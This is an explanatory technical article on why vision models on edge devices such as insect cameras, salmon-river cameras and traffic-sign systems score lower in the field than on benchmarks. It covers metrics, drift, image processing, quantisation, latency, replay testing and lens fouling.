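# Benchmark accuracy and long-term field performance of vision models on edge hardware

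## What a benchmark score measures and what a deployed camera must do

A computer-vision model takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as a box around a deer or the name of an insect. Researchers usually judge such a model by its benchmark score, which is its result on a fixed set of images that people have labelled. Many of these models now run on edge hardware, meaning computers at or near the camera with limited memory, power, cooling and network access. Roadside cameras, wildlife cameras and farm sensors work this way, often for months with nobody checking the answers. Field performance is the same measure computed on what the deployed camera records, at a stated time and place. It can be lower than the benchmark score on the first day and decline further afterwards.

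*Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring* (Vuilliomenet, Jones and Wilson, 2026) reviewed 82 studies published between 2017 and 2025 and called long-term loss of performance "systematically under-studied". Few of the studies reported accuracy over the length of a deployment or how the seasons affected detection.

### One image, from meadow to output

Sittinger, Uhler and colleagues (2024), in *Insect detect*, describe a camera simple enough to understand in full. In 2023 they ran five of them in orchard meadows in southwestern Germany from mid-May to mid-September, recording a total of 1,919 hours. Each camera is solar-powered and mounted on a post above a sheet printed with coloured flower shapes, where insects land.

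Light from a hoverfly on the sheet passes into the weatherproof housing and through the lens, and any dust or water in its path marks every picture from then on. A 12-megapixel sensor converts the light into pixel values. The camera sets focus, exposure and white balance automatically, so the same insect can produce different values in sun and under cloud. Software then shrinks the frame to 320 by 320 pixels. For a 4K frame of 3840 by 2160, this divides the width by 12 and the height by 6.75, so an insect 60 pixels wide and 60 high becomes about 5 wide and 9 high.

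The shrunken frame goes to the detector, a network called YOLOv5n. It has 1.76 million parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and has been converted to a format that the camera's own chip can run. The detector returns boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the software keeps those above 0.5. About once a second, the device crops each tracked insect from the full-resolution frame and saves the image. A separate classifier later sorts these crops into 27 classes on an ordinary computer.

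The published scores for the detector cover only part of this chain. They come from testing the model on 133 images before it was converted for the chip. The team drew those images at random from a collection made with a prototype in 2022, which also supplied the training images. They also chose YOLOv5n as the default partly because it scored best on these 133 images, and choosing a model this way tends to inflate its score slightly.

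### What the numbers count

A detector's box counts as correct if it overlaps the hand-drawn box enough. Overlap is measured as intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, offset sideways by 3 pixels, share 70 pixels out of 130, which gives 0.54 and passes the usual threshold of 0.5. With an offset of 4 pixels, they share 60 out of 140, or 0.43, and the detector's box counts as wrong. When an insect is only a few pixels wide, an offset of one or two pixels can be enough to fail the threshold.

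Suppose four insects sit on the sheet and the detector returns five boxes. In order of confidence (invented figures):

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

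Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real insects that the detector found. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector keeps four boxes, and precision and recall are both 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases precision to 1.00 but lowers recall to 0.50. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, suits a classifier that gives one label per image but not a detector, because there is no sensible way to count the empty places where a detector correctly drew nothing.

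Average precision summarizes the whole table in one number. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the version used with COCO, a standard photo collection with 80 object categories. For each of 101 recall levels from 0 to 1, this version uses the highest precision the detector reaches at that recall or above, then averages those values. Here precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and zero after that because the detector never finds the fourth insect, so the average is about 0.69. Averaging again over categories gives mean average precision, or mAP. mAP50 uses the overlap threshold of 0.5, and mAP50:95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

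On its 133 images, the insect detector had an mAP50 of 0.969, a precision of 0.955 and a recall of 0.961. These figures are high, but mAP in particular can mislead anyone planning a deployment. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that average precision exists to compare algorithms and gives little information about how one configuration performs. A deployed camera runs at one threshold. If dim light halved every confidence in the table, the order of the boxes would stay the same and average precision would still be 0.69, but a camera with a threshold of 0.5 would report no insects.

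### When a test score carries over

A score on test images estimates field performance if both sets of images come from the same distribution, with the same probabilities of particular scenes, light, equipment, objects and labelling rules. The only remaining error is then chance, which matters little for the insect detector. Its 133 images contain roughly 210 labelled objects, based on the average for the whole collection, so the recall figure has a margin of about 2.6 percentage points either side. But that margin allows only for a different draw from the 2022 prototype images, not for a new meadow or a wet September. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that deployment conditions define the population an evaluation is about, and so belong in the claim. Its example is automated driving, where a result applies to particular roads, weather and traffic.

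Sittinger and colleagues tested their classifier on both selected images and a camera's full output, which is unusual. It was right on 97.2% of 2,125 test images, but the team had mostly chosen crops whose class was clearly identifiable. For a more realistic test, they ran it on all 93,215 crops that one camera took between 11 August and 18 September 2023, checked every classification by hand, and added crops of rarer classes from the other four cameras. The classifier still did well on hoverflies, their main interest. Its accuracy was very low for wasps, beetles, bugs and the catch-all class "other", even though it had correctly classified all 52 wasps in the first test.

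The comparison cannot show that the model got worse in the field, because it matches field images from a single period against a curated test set. The classifier may have been just as poor on such wasps in May.

### Splitting the gap in two

Write B for the benchmark score and A(t) for field performance t months after installation. Then

gap(t) = B − A(t) = [B − A(0)] + [A(0) − A(t)]

The first-day loss, B − A(0), is the benchmark score minus the accuracy at installation, and it comes from differences between the test set and the installed camera. The later loss, A(0) − A(t), is the drop in accuracy after installation. Suppose a hypothetical detector has a recall of 0.92 on the benchmark, 0.84 in its first weeks outdoors, and 0.71 after eight months. The total gap is 21 percentage points, of which 8 were there from the start and 13 came later. An operator who knew only the benchmark and eight-month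 figures might well report a 21-point decline and send someone to clean the lens, but cleaning could not recover the first 8 points.

The subtraction only works if B, A(0) and A(t) are the same measure, with the same labelling rule and threshold. The difference between a benchmark mAP and the precision on whatever images came back from the field is meaningless. A(0) also takes days or weeks to measure, so it reflects the season in which the camera starts running.

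Dividing the gap further by cause is harder. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), on language models in medicine, defines the gap as a similar difference and splits it into contributions from each assumption that fails. It warns that these contributions depend on the order in which they are counted. Suppose a dirty lens alone lowers accuracy by 5 points, dusk alone lowers it by 5, and the two together lower it by 16 (again, invented figures). Counting the dirt first attributes 5 points to dirt and 11 to dusk, while counting dusk first swaps the shares. The split by time avoids this problem because A(0) can be measured.

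### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the images a model receives or in their relation to the correct answers. Terms for the kinds of drift are inconsistent. According to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), which collects the synonyms, some authors use "concept shift" for a changed relation and others for a sudden change. Notation is less ambiguous, so let x be the image and y the correct answer. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) takes its definitions from Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012), who separate changes in P(x), in P(y) and in P(y|x).

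When only P(x) changes, the pictures look different but the right answer for any given picture stays the same. Fang, Chou and colleagues (2026) ran cameras at 18 off-grid salmon rivers on the Pacific coast of North America from April to November 2025. Their paper, *ATLAS*, describes how quickly cloudy water, light and vegetation altered the view. The correct label for a salmon is the same in cloudy water, and whether the model becomes less accurate depends largely on whether its training images included cloudy water, so drift in P(x) can be large and harmless. Drift is called harmful here if it lowers field performance by more than a stated tolerance.

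P(y) is the class mix, the share of each kind of object among those that pass the camera. A change in it can greatly lower a score even if the model handles each class exactly as before. Suppose a detector reports an animal in 90% of frames that contain one and in 5% of empty frames. When half the frames contain an animal, its precision is 95%. In a quiet season, when one frame in twenty does, its precision falls to 49%, although recall is still 90%.

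When P(y|x) changes, the same image has a different correct label. The biologists who worked with Fang and colleagues changed their requirements during the season. Once the task is to count only adults moving upstream, a clip of a fish drifting downstream goes from a correct detection to a false alarm. A benchmark's labelling rule can also differ from its user's from the start. In the insect detector's training data, 233 of the 2,132 labelled objects were shadows of insects, and the team merged all the labels into a single class, "insect". An ecologist who wants to count only bodies would not label those shadows as insects.

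*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that these categories overlap. Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y)P(y)/P(x), shows one way this happens. If a blurred crop fits a wasp and a hoverfly equally well, and hoverflies outnumber wasps nine to one, the best answer is "hoverfly", which is right nine times in ten. If the two insects become equally common, the same answer is right only half the time. Only the class mix P(y) has changed, but this also changes P(y|x) for that image.

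### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Drift also differs in its timing. A sudden change happens between one image and the next, as when a branch knocks the camera or new firmware alters the exposure. In the technical literature, "gradual" drift means that old and new conditions coexist for a while before the new one takes over, as in October, when deer in summer coats and deer in winter coats walk past the same camera. "Incremental" drift means that a single condition changes slowly, as when a film of dust on the lens thickens each week. Here "gradual" covers both, but the difference matters for detection. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) calls incremental drift very difficult to detect, because neighbouring observations hardly differ, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* leaves it out of its tests.

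In recurring change, an earlier condition returns. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as its example, and they are also the hardest case to describe fairly for outdoor cameras. Suppose a frozen model, one whose weights nobody changes after deployment, has a recall of 0.84 in September, 0.71 in January and 0.83 in May. A trial from September to January would show a loss of 13 points, while one from January to May would show a gain of 12. The model has not decayed, but the higher recall in May does not help a driver who depends on the camera for deer warnings in January.

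An honest account of field performance should report both lasting decline and how badly the camera can serve its users, which need different numbers. Comparing a month with the same month a year later better shows lasting decline, but takes more than a year of data. Results from the worst month show how badly the camera can serve its users. Published accounts often fail to separate the two. Fang and colleagues, for instance, cite evidence that models do worse when moved to another river, season or kind of light, then state that performance degrades over time without giving a measurement of that decline in the passage.

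### What edge hardware adds

Drift affects models in data centres too. On a small computer in a forest it is harder to withstand and much harder to notice.

One reason is model size. *Is Low Power Enough?* (2026) notes that some accelerator chips for battery-powered devices hold less than half a megabyte of weights. Even the small insect detector would take up about 1.8 megabytes at one byte per parameter. Engineers get models to fit by using compact designs, smaller input images and quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory needed for parameters by three quarters. The effect on accuracy varies and is not always negative. The fifth version of MegaDetector, a widely used animal detector, has 121 million parameters, a precision of 96% and a recall of 73%. Vuilliomenet and colleagues report that a compact sixth version with 22 million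 parameters reached 92% precision and 85% recall. Which version is better depends on whether a false alarm or a missed animal does more harm.

Visits are also rare. Reaching the salmon cameras often took boats and seaplanes. During an earlier trial at one riverside site, bad weather drained the batteries five times, with a median outage of 120 hours, and each time someone had to restart the system by hand. Some devices fail altogether. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a review of camera-trap studies, describes 36 custom video traps, of which 7 never worked and 22 stopped early. Outages also bias the record, because solar-powered cameras lose power in long spells of dull weather, when the pictures are probably hardest for the model. The images they do record will therefore tend to make the model look better than it was.

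Above all, field cameras send back few images for anyone to label. The satellite terminals at the salmon sites drew 66 watts while transmitting, compared with less than 10 for the camera and computer, and during the worst overcast spell, one site collected enough energy to transmit for less than 20 minutes a day. *Project SPARROW and the Future of Conservation Technology* (Lavista Ferres, Chalmers and colleagues, 2026) describes a solar-powered wildlife monitor, with 15 units at seven locations, that typically turns on its satellite link for one hour a day and leaves it off when the battery is low. Long-range, low-power radio carries messages of under 250 bytes, so a single cropped insect image of 5 to 10 kilobytes would need at least 20 to 40 of them. Many devices send only the model's outputs.

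If a camera uploads only its detections, people can check them and calculate precision, but they can't calculate recall because they never see the animals the model missed. Fang and colleagues addressed this by reserving a small part of each upload for other clips, some chosen at random and some because the model was uncertain about them. The random clips, weighted by how common each viewing condition was, could be used to estimate what the scoring missed, but only among fish that had triggered the motion detector.

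## Losses that appear on the first day: device, image processing and video

The first-day loss occurs before dirt settles or the season changes, but an operator who never measured it can mistake it for drift. It can come from images harder than those in the benchmark, the camera's own processing, the software that prepares images for the model, or slow model output.

### Traffic signs in still images and in video

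Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, report losses of 20 to 30 points between still images and video. They built Edge-TSR, a traffic-sign recognition system for the Jetson Orin Nano, a $399 computer that fits on a dashboard. Their still images come from INTSD, a benchmark of night-time road scenes in India. For the video test, they used the recordings that the INTSD images came from and added one new video with unfamiliar signs. They labelled all 50,732 frames by hand. About half contain signs, with 62,707 labelled boxes in total.

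Three existing models did much worse on the video:

| Model | mAP50, still images | mAP50, video | Loss (points) | Accuracy, still images | Accuracy, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-LLTS | 90.0 | 60.5 | 29.5 | 83.9% | 63.0% |
| YOLO-TS | 90.8 | 70.5 | 20.3 | 89.7% | 72.9% |
| LENS-Net | 94.5 | 65.7 | 28.7 | 88.4% | 68.6% |

These video scores come from the busiest of the four videos, which has 27,030 frames. Mishra and colleagues attribute the loss to continuous video, where blur and changing light make predictions unstable. But the three models processed each frame independently and with no time limit, so they would return the same boxes for a frame whether it came from a video or a folder of photos. The loss must therefore come mostly from which frames the test included and how people labelled them.

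The video test differs from INTSD in both its frames and its labels. INTSD left out frames with severe glare or motion blur, while the video test kept every frame. The new labels also cover partly hidden and blurred signs, leaving out only those too faint or small to make out. A sign counts again in every frame where it appears, so a slow approach adds many labels of the same sign while it is still small and distant. However, the models trained on INTSD images, and some video frames may be near-copies of those images, which would make the video easier.

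The study does not divide the 20 to 30 points among these causes. Results from its other videos suggest that distance matters but do not isolate its effect. On unlit rural roads, the average sign covered about 4,700 pixels, compared with 13,200 in the busy video, and Edge-TSR's own mAP50 was 56.6 instead of 73.1, but the rural roads were also darker. A cleaner test would score the INTSD frames under both the old and the new labels, then add the remaining clear frames, and finally the blurred ones.

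A model that scores 90 on a benchmark may still reach only 60 or 70 on everything the camera records, and anyone planning a deployment needs to allow for that. This gap is a difference between two test sets, not a decline over time. A similar gap can appear when researchers collect new test images for an old benchmark. The same distinction applies to Edge-TSR's mAP50 of 61.2 in rain. An operator who measured the busy video first and the rainy one later would see a 12-point drop even though the system had not deteriorated.

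### Combining several views of one sign

Edge-TSR detects signs in every third frame, tracks each one, and passes a crop to a 41-class classifier. It stores the last five labels for each tracked sign. When at least three agree, with an average confidence above 0.6, the system locks that label. To replace it, a different label must account for at least three of the five stored labels and have an average confidence at least 0.05 higher. A sign classified correctly three times therefore keeps its label when a headlight washes out the next frame.

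Combining voting with locking raised classification accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%, a gain of 10.58 points. Voting alone gained 0.42 points, and locking based on confidence instead of votes lost 2.11 points.

The gain is real for this system, but it is weaker evidence about others. Mishra and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same busy video that they used to measure the gain. Without the memory, Edge-TSR was also less accurate than YOLO-TS running frame by frame, so its final lead over that model was only 2.4 points. When the team added the same tracking, voting and filtering rules to YOLO-TS, its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 67.0%, partly because a size rule designed to remove small advertisements relabelled 13.4% of its boxes as "unknown". Combining frames also doesn't help when the classifier repeats the same mistake. In one example, it labelled a decorative blue board as a direction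 sign with 89% confidence, which was high enough for the system to lock in the wrong answer.

### Speed, heat and a 55-minute drive

When Edge-TSR processed every frame, it managed 13.25 frames per second because its software classified signs one after another. A frame took about 31 milliseconds of computation plus roughly 21 for each sign, so a frame with 11 signs took about 259. Thermal throttling, in which a chip lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot, is a common worry with small sealed computers, but it did not limit the system. The graphics chip stayed below 61°C and was only 66% busy. Processing every third frame raised the rate to 31.63 frames per second.

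The team then drove 26 km in 55 minutes with the computer on the dashboard. The processing rate fell to 16.18 frames per second, while the camera supplied 30. Detection and tracking took 66 milliseconds, up from 37, and classifying one sign took 35, up from 22. The likely causes include camera capture, logging and changes in clock speed, but the team did not separate their effects. The graphics chip averaged 48°C, about 6 degrees cooler than on the bench, which the team attributes to the car's air conditioning.

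The study provides first-day figures for speed and temperature, but it reports no labelled accuracy for the drive's 10,371 recognition decisions, so it provides none for field performance. The device never came close to throttling, but the drive lasted 55 minutes in a cooled car. The result can't be extended to months in a sealed box on a pole, where summer sun could cause throttling.

### The same scene through different cameras

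The camera changes an image before the model receives it. Its image signal processor, a chip or program, reconstructs full colour from the sensor's readings, corrects for the lens, balances the colours and removes noise. The camera then usually compresses the result. Manufacturers make different choices at each step.

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room and photographed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from several angles. One frozen model classified all 68,125 photos. Its accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14 to 17% of the images it was right on at least one phone's photo and wrong on another's. Average accuracy can hide this inconsistency. For example, a model can classify 60 of 100 pictures correctly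 on each of two phones but be right on only one phone for 16 of them, 8 on the first phone and 8 on the second.

To find the cause, the team took unprocessed photos from two of the phones and converted them with two different programs. This alone switched 14.1% of the answers between right and wrong. Saving the photos in four file formats produced disagreement on 9.7%, and using three levels of JPEG compression produced disagreement on 7.6%. These shares overlap, so they should not be added together. Answers can also differ between photos from the same device. Two photos of a water bottle, taken about a second apart by the same untouched phone, produced the answers "water bottle" and "bubble". A comparison of devices therefore needs repeated shots from each one to measure this variation.

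Newer work uses real scenes and objects instead of a screen. *UniISP* (2026) describes a learned image processor tested on low-light outdoor photos of people, bicycles and cars. On photos from a Nikon camera, the detector's mAP was 38.4 when the system had trained on Nikon images and 32.1 when it had trained on Sony images. For someone replacing a camera, this 6.3-point difference matters more than the 2.1 points by which the Sony-trained system trailed a detector that received the Nikon's raw data. The paper calls the transfer robust because of that smaller gap.

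Comparisons between devices are easier to interpret when both record the same objects. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) describes photographing the same 103 samples, of varying cloudiness, with a Samsung and a Huawei phone. Even this design cannot separate the effect of the Huawei's sensor from the effects of its lens, software and varying exposure settings. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026), a model that measures ultrasound images had an average error of 2.34 mm on 200 images from a standard collection and 16.12 mm on 18 images from a cheap handheld probe. This comparison was unpaired, so the 6.9-fold increase may reflect differences between the patients as well as between the devices.

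### Resizing, colour order and other software steps

Next, software converts the camera's picture into the model's numerical input, and even the resizing method matters. When the insect camera shrinks a 4K frame for its detector, each new pixel replaces 81 old ones. One method keeps only the nearest old pixel, another blends the four nearest, and a third averages the whole block. A thin leg or antenna may remain visible with one method and disappear with another.

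Outright mistakes do more damage. Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, introduced common ones into image classifiers on phones, one at a time:

| Change from what the model expects | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3 |
| Red and blue channels swapped | 7–19 |
| Pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | up to 20 |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39 |

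None of these errors causes a crash. With the wrong scaling, the model in effect receives a washed-out picture and still gets many answers right, so a developer may conclude that the model is mediocre. Detectors were less sensitive in the same study. Swapped colours and wrong scaling lowered their mAP by up to 4 points, and a different resizing method lowered it by only 0.1 points.

Software without bugs can also process images differently from the software used in training. *SysNoise* (2023) reports tests of four JPEG decoders, eleven resizing methods and several other variations. Changing the resizing method lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a mid-sized classifier, by 0.75 points on average and 1.69 at worst. For a tiny network designed for microcontrollers, the losses were 4.0 and 9.3 points. All the changes together lowered accuracy by almost 10 points for the small network and about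 4 for ResNet-50, while one detector's mAP fell 10.7 points from 37.4. These combined losses are closer to a worst case than to the loss on a typical device.

Much of the resizing loss is avoidable. A ResNet-50 trained with one resizing method scored between 72.1% and 76.6% when tested with six. When training switched among the methods at random, scores ranged from 75.8% to 76.4%, so the best score fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

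### Converting weights to 8-bit integers

Many edge chips work fastest with 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. Qiu and colleagues give a simple conversion. If a set of numbers lies between a minimum and a maximum, each number x becomes

q = round(255 × (x − min) / (max − min))

and the approximate original is

x′ = min + (q / 255) × (max − min)

If the values run from −1 to 3 and x is 0.5, then 255 × 1.5 / 4 is 95.625, which rounds to 96. Converting back gives 0.506, an error of 0.006. The same arithmetic applies to the model's weights and the values passed between its layers.

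Engineers use sample images to set the range for the values between layers, so a poor sample causes errors. If one unusual image stretches the maximum from 3 to 30, the gap between neighbouring steps grows from 0.016 to 0.12, and 0.5 comes back as 0.459. If the sample is too narrow and the maximum is set at 3, a value of 4 comes back as 3. If the sample images were dim, a camera that later faces snow or headlights could produce many values above the maximum.

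Qiu and colleagues found that successful conversion changed accuracy by no more than about 3 points either way in most of the classifiers they tested, but failed conversion could reduce it to zero. They traced one failure to a faulty operation in the phone's optimised software and another to a layer that averages neighbouring values.

Two chips can also produce different results when running the same 8-bit model. If one rounds 95.625 to the nearest integer and another rounds it down, they get 96 and 95. *MLVC* (2026), a paper on video compression, describes differences in rounding rules and precision across Apple, Intel and Qualcomm devices, even though engineers generally expect integer arithmetic to match exactly. This does not show how often such small differences would change a recognition model's answer.

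Some losses after conversion have causes other than using fewer bits. When Mishra and colleagues converted Edge-TSR's models to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for running models faster, precision averaged over sign classes fell by about 3 points, though overall accuracy barely changed. Precision fell just as much with 32-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which suggests that the conversion itself caused the drop.

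### Counting the delay

Ordinary scoring compares a model's answer with the frame it processed, however long the answer took, but a driver needs to know where things are now. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a score that includes the delay. At each labelled moment t, it compares the latest answer the model finished before t with the true scene at t. In an example from *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), a slow detector is still working on frame 1 when frame 2 arrives, so it misses frame 2 and its answer for frame 1 is scored against frame 3.

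Suppose a sign 40 pixels wide moves sideways by 8 pixels per frame, and the detector draws a perfect box around it. The usual threshold for a correct detection is an overlap of 0.5. If the box arrives one frame late, it and the sign share 32 of their combined 48 pixels of width, an overlap of 0.67, so the detection still counts as correct. If it arrives two frames late, or 67 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, they share 24 of 56 pixels, and the overlap of 0.43 is too low.

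On urban driving video, Li and colleagues found that average precision fell from 38.0 to 6.2 when they counted the processing delay. Tracking objects and predicting where they would be when the detector finished raised it to 17.8. Even a simulated computer with unlimited graphics chips reached only 20.3, because each frame still took time to process. This evaluation needs labels for every frame, which are expensive. They found that labels from a slow, accurate model could replace human ones when comparing detectors. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99, although their absolute values differed.

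None of the Edge-TSR accuracy figures account for delay. LENS-Net's mAP50 of 65.7 on video is not reduced for slow processing, although the model could process only 0.44 frames per second on the Jetson's main processor. At 30 km/h, a car would travel about 19 metres before each result arrived. Ordinary scoring can also miss thermal throttling, because halving the clock speed can double the delay without changing the predicted boxes. The same can happen when software moves work from the accelerator to the main processor without warning. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (Pitchai Muthu, 2026) advises engineers to check for this on the target device. Delay can matter more than several points of mAP when the system has to warn a driver, but a fraction of a second hardly affects a daily insect count unless the tracker loses the insect.

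### The replay test

A replay test shows how much of the first-day loss comes from the deployed software and chip. The engineer runs a stored set of labelled images through the original model on a workstation, then runs the same files through the deployed system. The camera, lighting and scene can't affect the comparison, so any difference in results must come from opening the files, resizing them, converting the model, running it on the chip or processing its output.

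Cidon and colleagues ran a version of this test on five phones. Only 0.64% of the answers switched between right and wrong from one phone to another, far below the 14 to 17% for live photos. Two phones opened JPEG files slightly differently from the other three. The disagreement disappeared when the team used PNG files, which store exact pixel values, so the phones' processors had not caused it. Most of the disagreement in live photos therefore came from earlier steps, in the cameras.

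If the scores differ, the engineer can compare the two systems layer by layer, as Qiu and colleagues did. For each layer, they divided the typical difference between the outputs by the range of the layer's values. A difference at the model's input points to resizing, colour order or scaling, while a sudden jump later on points to a particular operation. In one 8-bit network, the jump came at the second layer and led them to the faulty operation in the phone's software.

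The earlier hypothetical detector had a recall of 0.92 on the benchmark and 0.84 in its first weeks outdoors. If replaying the benchmark images on the device gives 0.90, the software and chip account for 2 of the 8 points lost. The other 6 come from the camera, the scene, the labels or the timing of live operation. Replay cannot show how much each of these contributes, because stored images bypass the lens and sensor, and the model can finish processing one before the next is loaded.

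The test is more useful when the operator repeats it. If recall outdoors has fallen to 0.71 by the eighth month but replaying the stored images still gives 0.90, the later loss probably comes from the lens, the light, what passes the camera or slower live operation. If the replay score has also fallen, the operator should check for a software update or a changed setting before sending someone to clean the lens.

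The full layer-by-layer logs that Qiu and colleagues recorded for 8-bit models took up 44 to 177 megabytes, which would be far too large for most field links. A device could instead store the expected answers with the test images and send back only the number of answers that no longer match, which would fit in a single radio message.

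## Dirt, water and glare: when the camera cannot see well

Dirt on the lens is an obvious possible cause when a camera's results get worse, and one of the few that wiping with a cloth can fix. Replaying stored images cannot reveal it. Dirt may have no noticeable effect, or it may lower a model's score by more than half, depending on how much of the glass it covers, where on the glass it is and how far it is from the lens.

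### How a speck changes the picture

A camera focused on a distant road cannot also focus on a speck a centimetre from its lens. The lens collects light from each point on the road across its whole opening and focuses it to one point in the picture. The speck blocks a little of the light headed for many of these points, so it appears as a broad, faint shadow instead of a small dark dot.

Suppose the opening has diameter A and a speck of diameter w sits on a protective window at distance d in front of it. The light from one distant point crosses the window as a beam about A wide. If the speck is smaller than the opening, it blocks at most (w/A)² of any beam, and its shadow covers an angle of

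2 × arctan((A + w) / 2d)

If the lens opening is 4 mm wide, a 1 mm speck on the window dims the picture by at most about 6%. The speck's shadow is 28 degrees wide if the window is 1 cm from the lens and just under 6 degrees wide at 5 cm. A 10 mm splash of mud is wider than the opening, so it completely blocks part of the view. At 5 cm, the blocked part is about 7 degrees wide, and the partial shadow around it brings the total width to 16 degrees.

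Mud usually lands as many spots. When the housing's glass touches the lens, the blurred shadows of small spots overlap and dim the picture fairly evenly. When the glass is farther away, the shadows separate into patches, so some parts of the scene lose nearly all their light and others lose none. The same mud can therefore do different damage in different housings. A patch over the pavement also impairs a pedestrian detector more than one that hides only sky, which does no harm.

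A water drop acts as a small extra lens that shifts and smears whatever is behind it. Dust and condensation scatter light from the bright parts of a scene across the whole picture, which reduces contrast. Suppose an insect has a brightness of 60 and the petal under it 100. Contrast, the difference divided by the sum, is 40/160, or 0.25. A film that blocks 30% of the light without scattering any reduces the values to 42 and 70, and the contrast is still 0.25. If the film also adds 30 units of scattered light everywhere, the values become 72 and 100, and contrast drops to 0.16. If low sun on the glass raises the scattered light to 200 units, contrast drops to 0.05.

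With the same film of dirt on the camera, an operator could find no loss of accuracy at noon and a serious loss at sunset, because the dirt and the sun cause the loss together.

### Fouling, passing conditions and wear

Three kinds of trouble can produce similar pictures but need different remedies:

| Kind | Examples | How long it lasts | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouling on the lens or window | Mud, droplets, condensation, algae | Until something removes it | Wiping, rain, a heater |
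| Passing conditions in the scene | Low sun, fog, airborne dust | Usually minutes or hours | Waiting, a change of exposure, another kind of sensor |
| Wear in the camera | Scratches, defective pixels, shifted focus | Permanently | Repair or replacement |

Cleaning the lens helps separate the effect of fouling from other causes of decline. The hypothetical detector from earlier had a recall of 0.84 in its first weeks and 0.71 after eight months. Suppose someone cleans the lens and recall rises to 0.80 that same afternoon. Fouling then accounted for 9 of the 13 points lost, and the other 4 came from something else, perhaps wear, the season or a different mix of animals. The two measurements need to be close enough in time that the season does not change between them. In a longer trial, a second camera that someone keeps clean can provide the same comparison.

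The test has some awkward cases. Scratches scatter light much as dust does, so a scratched window still looks dirty in pictures after cleaning, and wiping with a gritty cloth can add more scratches. Condensation inside a sealed housing is fouling, but nobody can wipe it off from outside, and it may be gone by the time a technician arrives.

### Mud, water and steam on a glass plate

To measure the effect of dirt, researchers need pictures of the same view with and without it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *CLP*, put a smartphone in a 3D-printed holder that kept a thin glass plate 0, 1, 3 or 5 cm from the lens. They photographed 300 static scenes, indoors and outdoors, by day and by night. They took one picture of each scene without glass, plus one through clean glass and one through dirty glass at each distance. To dirty the plate, they sprayed it with water, fogged it with steam or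 splashed it with thick wet soil, using one method per scene.

Annotators outlined objects of 114 classes in the pictures taken without glass, and the team reused those outlines for the dirty pictures, so the labels are accurate even where mud makes the picture unreadable. But a model is also marked wrong for missing a cup that is completely hidden. That is the right rule for a user who needs to know about the cup, but it means no model could recover all of the loss.

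The models assign a class to every pixel. The score is mean intersection over union, the overlap measure used for boxes, here computed on the pixels of each class and averaged over classes. These are results for three of the models, in percent:

| Model | Clean glass, 5 cm | Water, 5 cm | Condensation, 5 cm | Mud, 0 cm | Mud, 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoMA | 57.5 | 51.5 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 22.5 |
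| DINOv2 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 39.3 | 40.2 | 24.2 |
| Mask2Former | 40.3 | 37.4 | 32.5 | 27.4 | 17.3 |

SoMA was trained only on pictures taken without glass in front of the camera. Its score fell from 57.5 with clean glass to 22.5 with mud at 5 cm, and the share of pixels it classified correctly fell from 82.5% to 53.5%. Mask2Former was trained on labelled examples of every kind of dirt at every distance, but its score still fell from 40.3 to 17.3 with mud at 5 cm.

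Mud alone does not explain the 35-point difference for SoMA. Each scene received only one kind of dirt, so the mud score comes from a fraction of the 60 test scenes, while the clean-glass score appears to cover all of them. DINOv2 scored higher through water than through clean glass, probably because the scenes with water were easier, since water is unlikely to improve the view. A fairer comparison would use only the mud scenes for both clean and muddy glass.

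Comparisons between distances avoid this problem because the team moved the same dirty plate. SoMA's score fell another 13.6 points when the mud was moved from 0 to 5 cm, while its score through condensation rose slightly, from 32.7 to 35.5. This fits the geometry, since mud shadows separate into opaque patches as the glass moves away and an even fog has no patches. Park and colleagues also compared the pictures and concluded that the position and coverage of dirt often matter more than its distance. The two results are compatible because the amount and position of mud differed greatly between plates.

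Repairing dirty pictures in software before passing them to the model hardly helped in these tests. Averaged over all conditions, DINOv2 scored 45.4 on the unrepaired pictures, 45.4 after the best repair program and 43.6 after another. Mask2Former gained 0.2 points at most. A repair program can fill a muddy patch with plausible texture, but it has no information about what was behind the patch. On edge hardware it would also use computing time and power.

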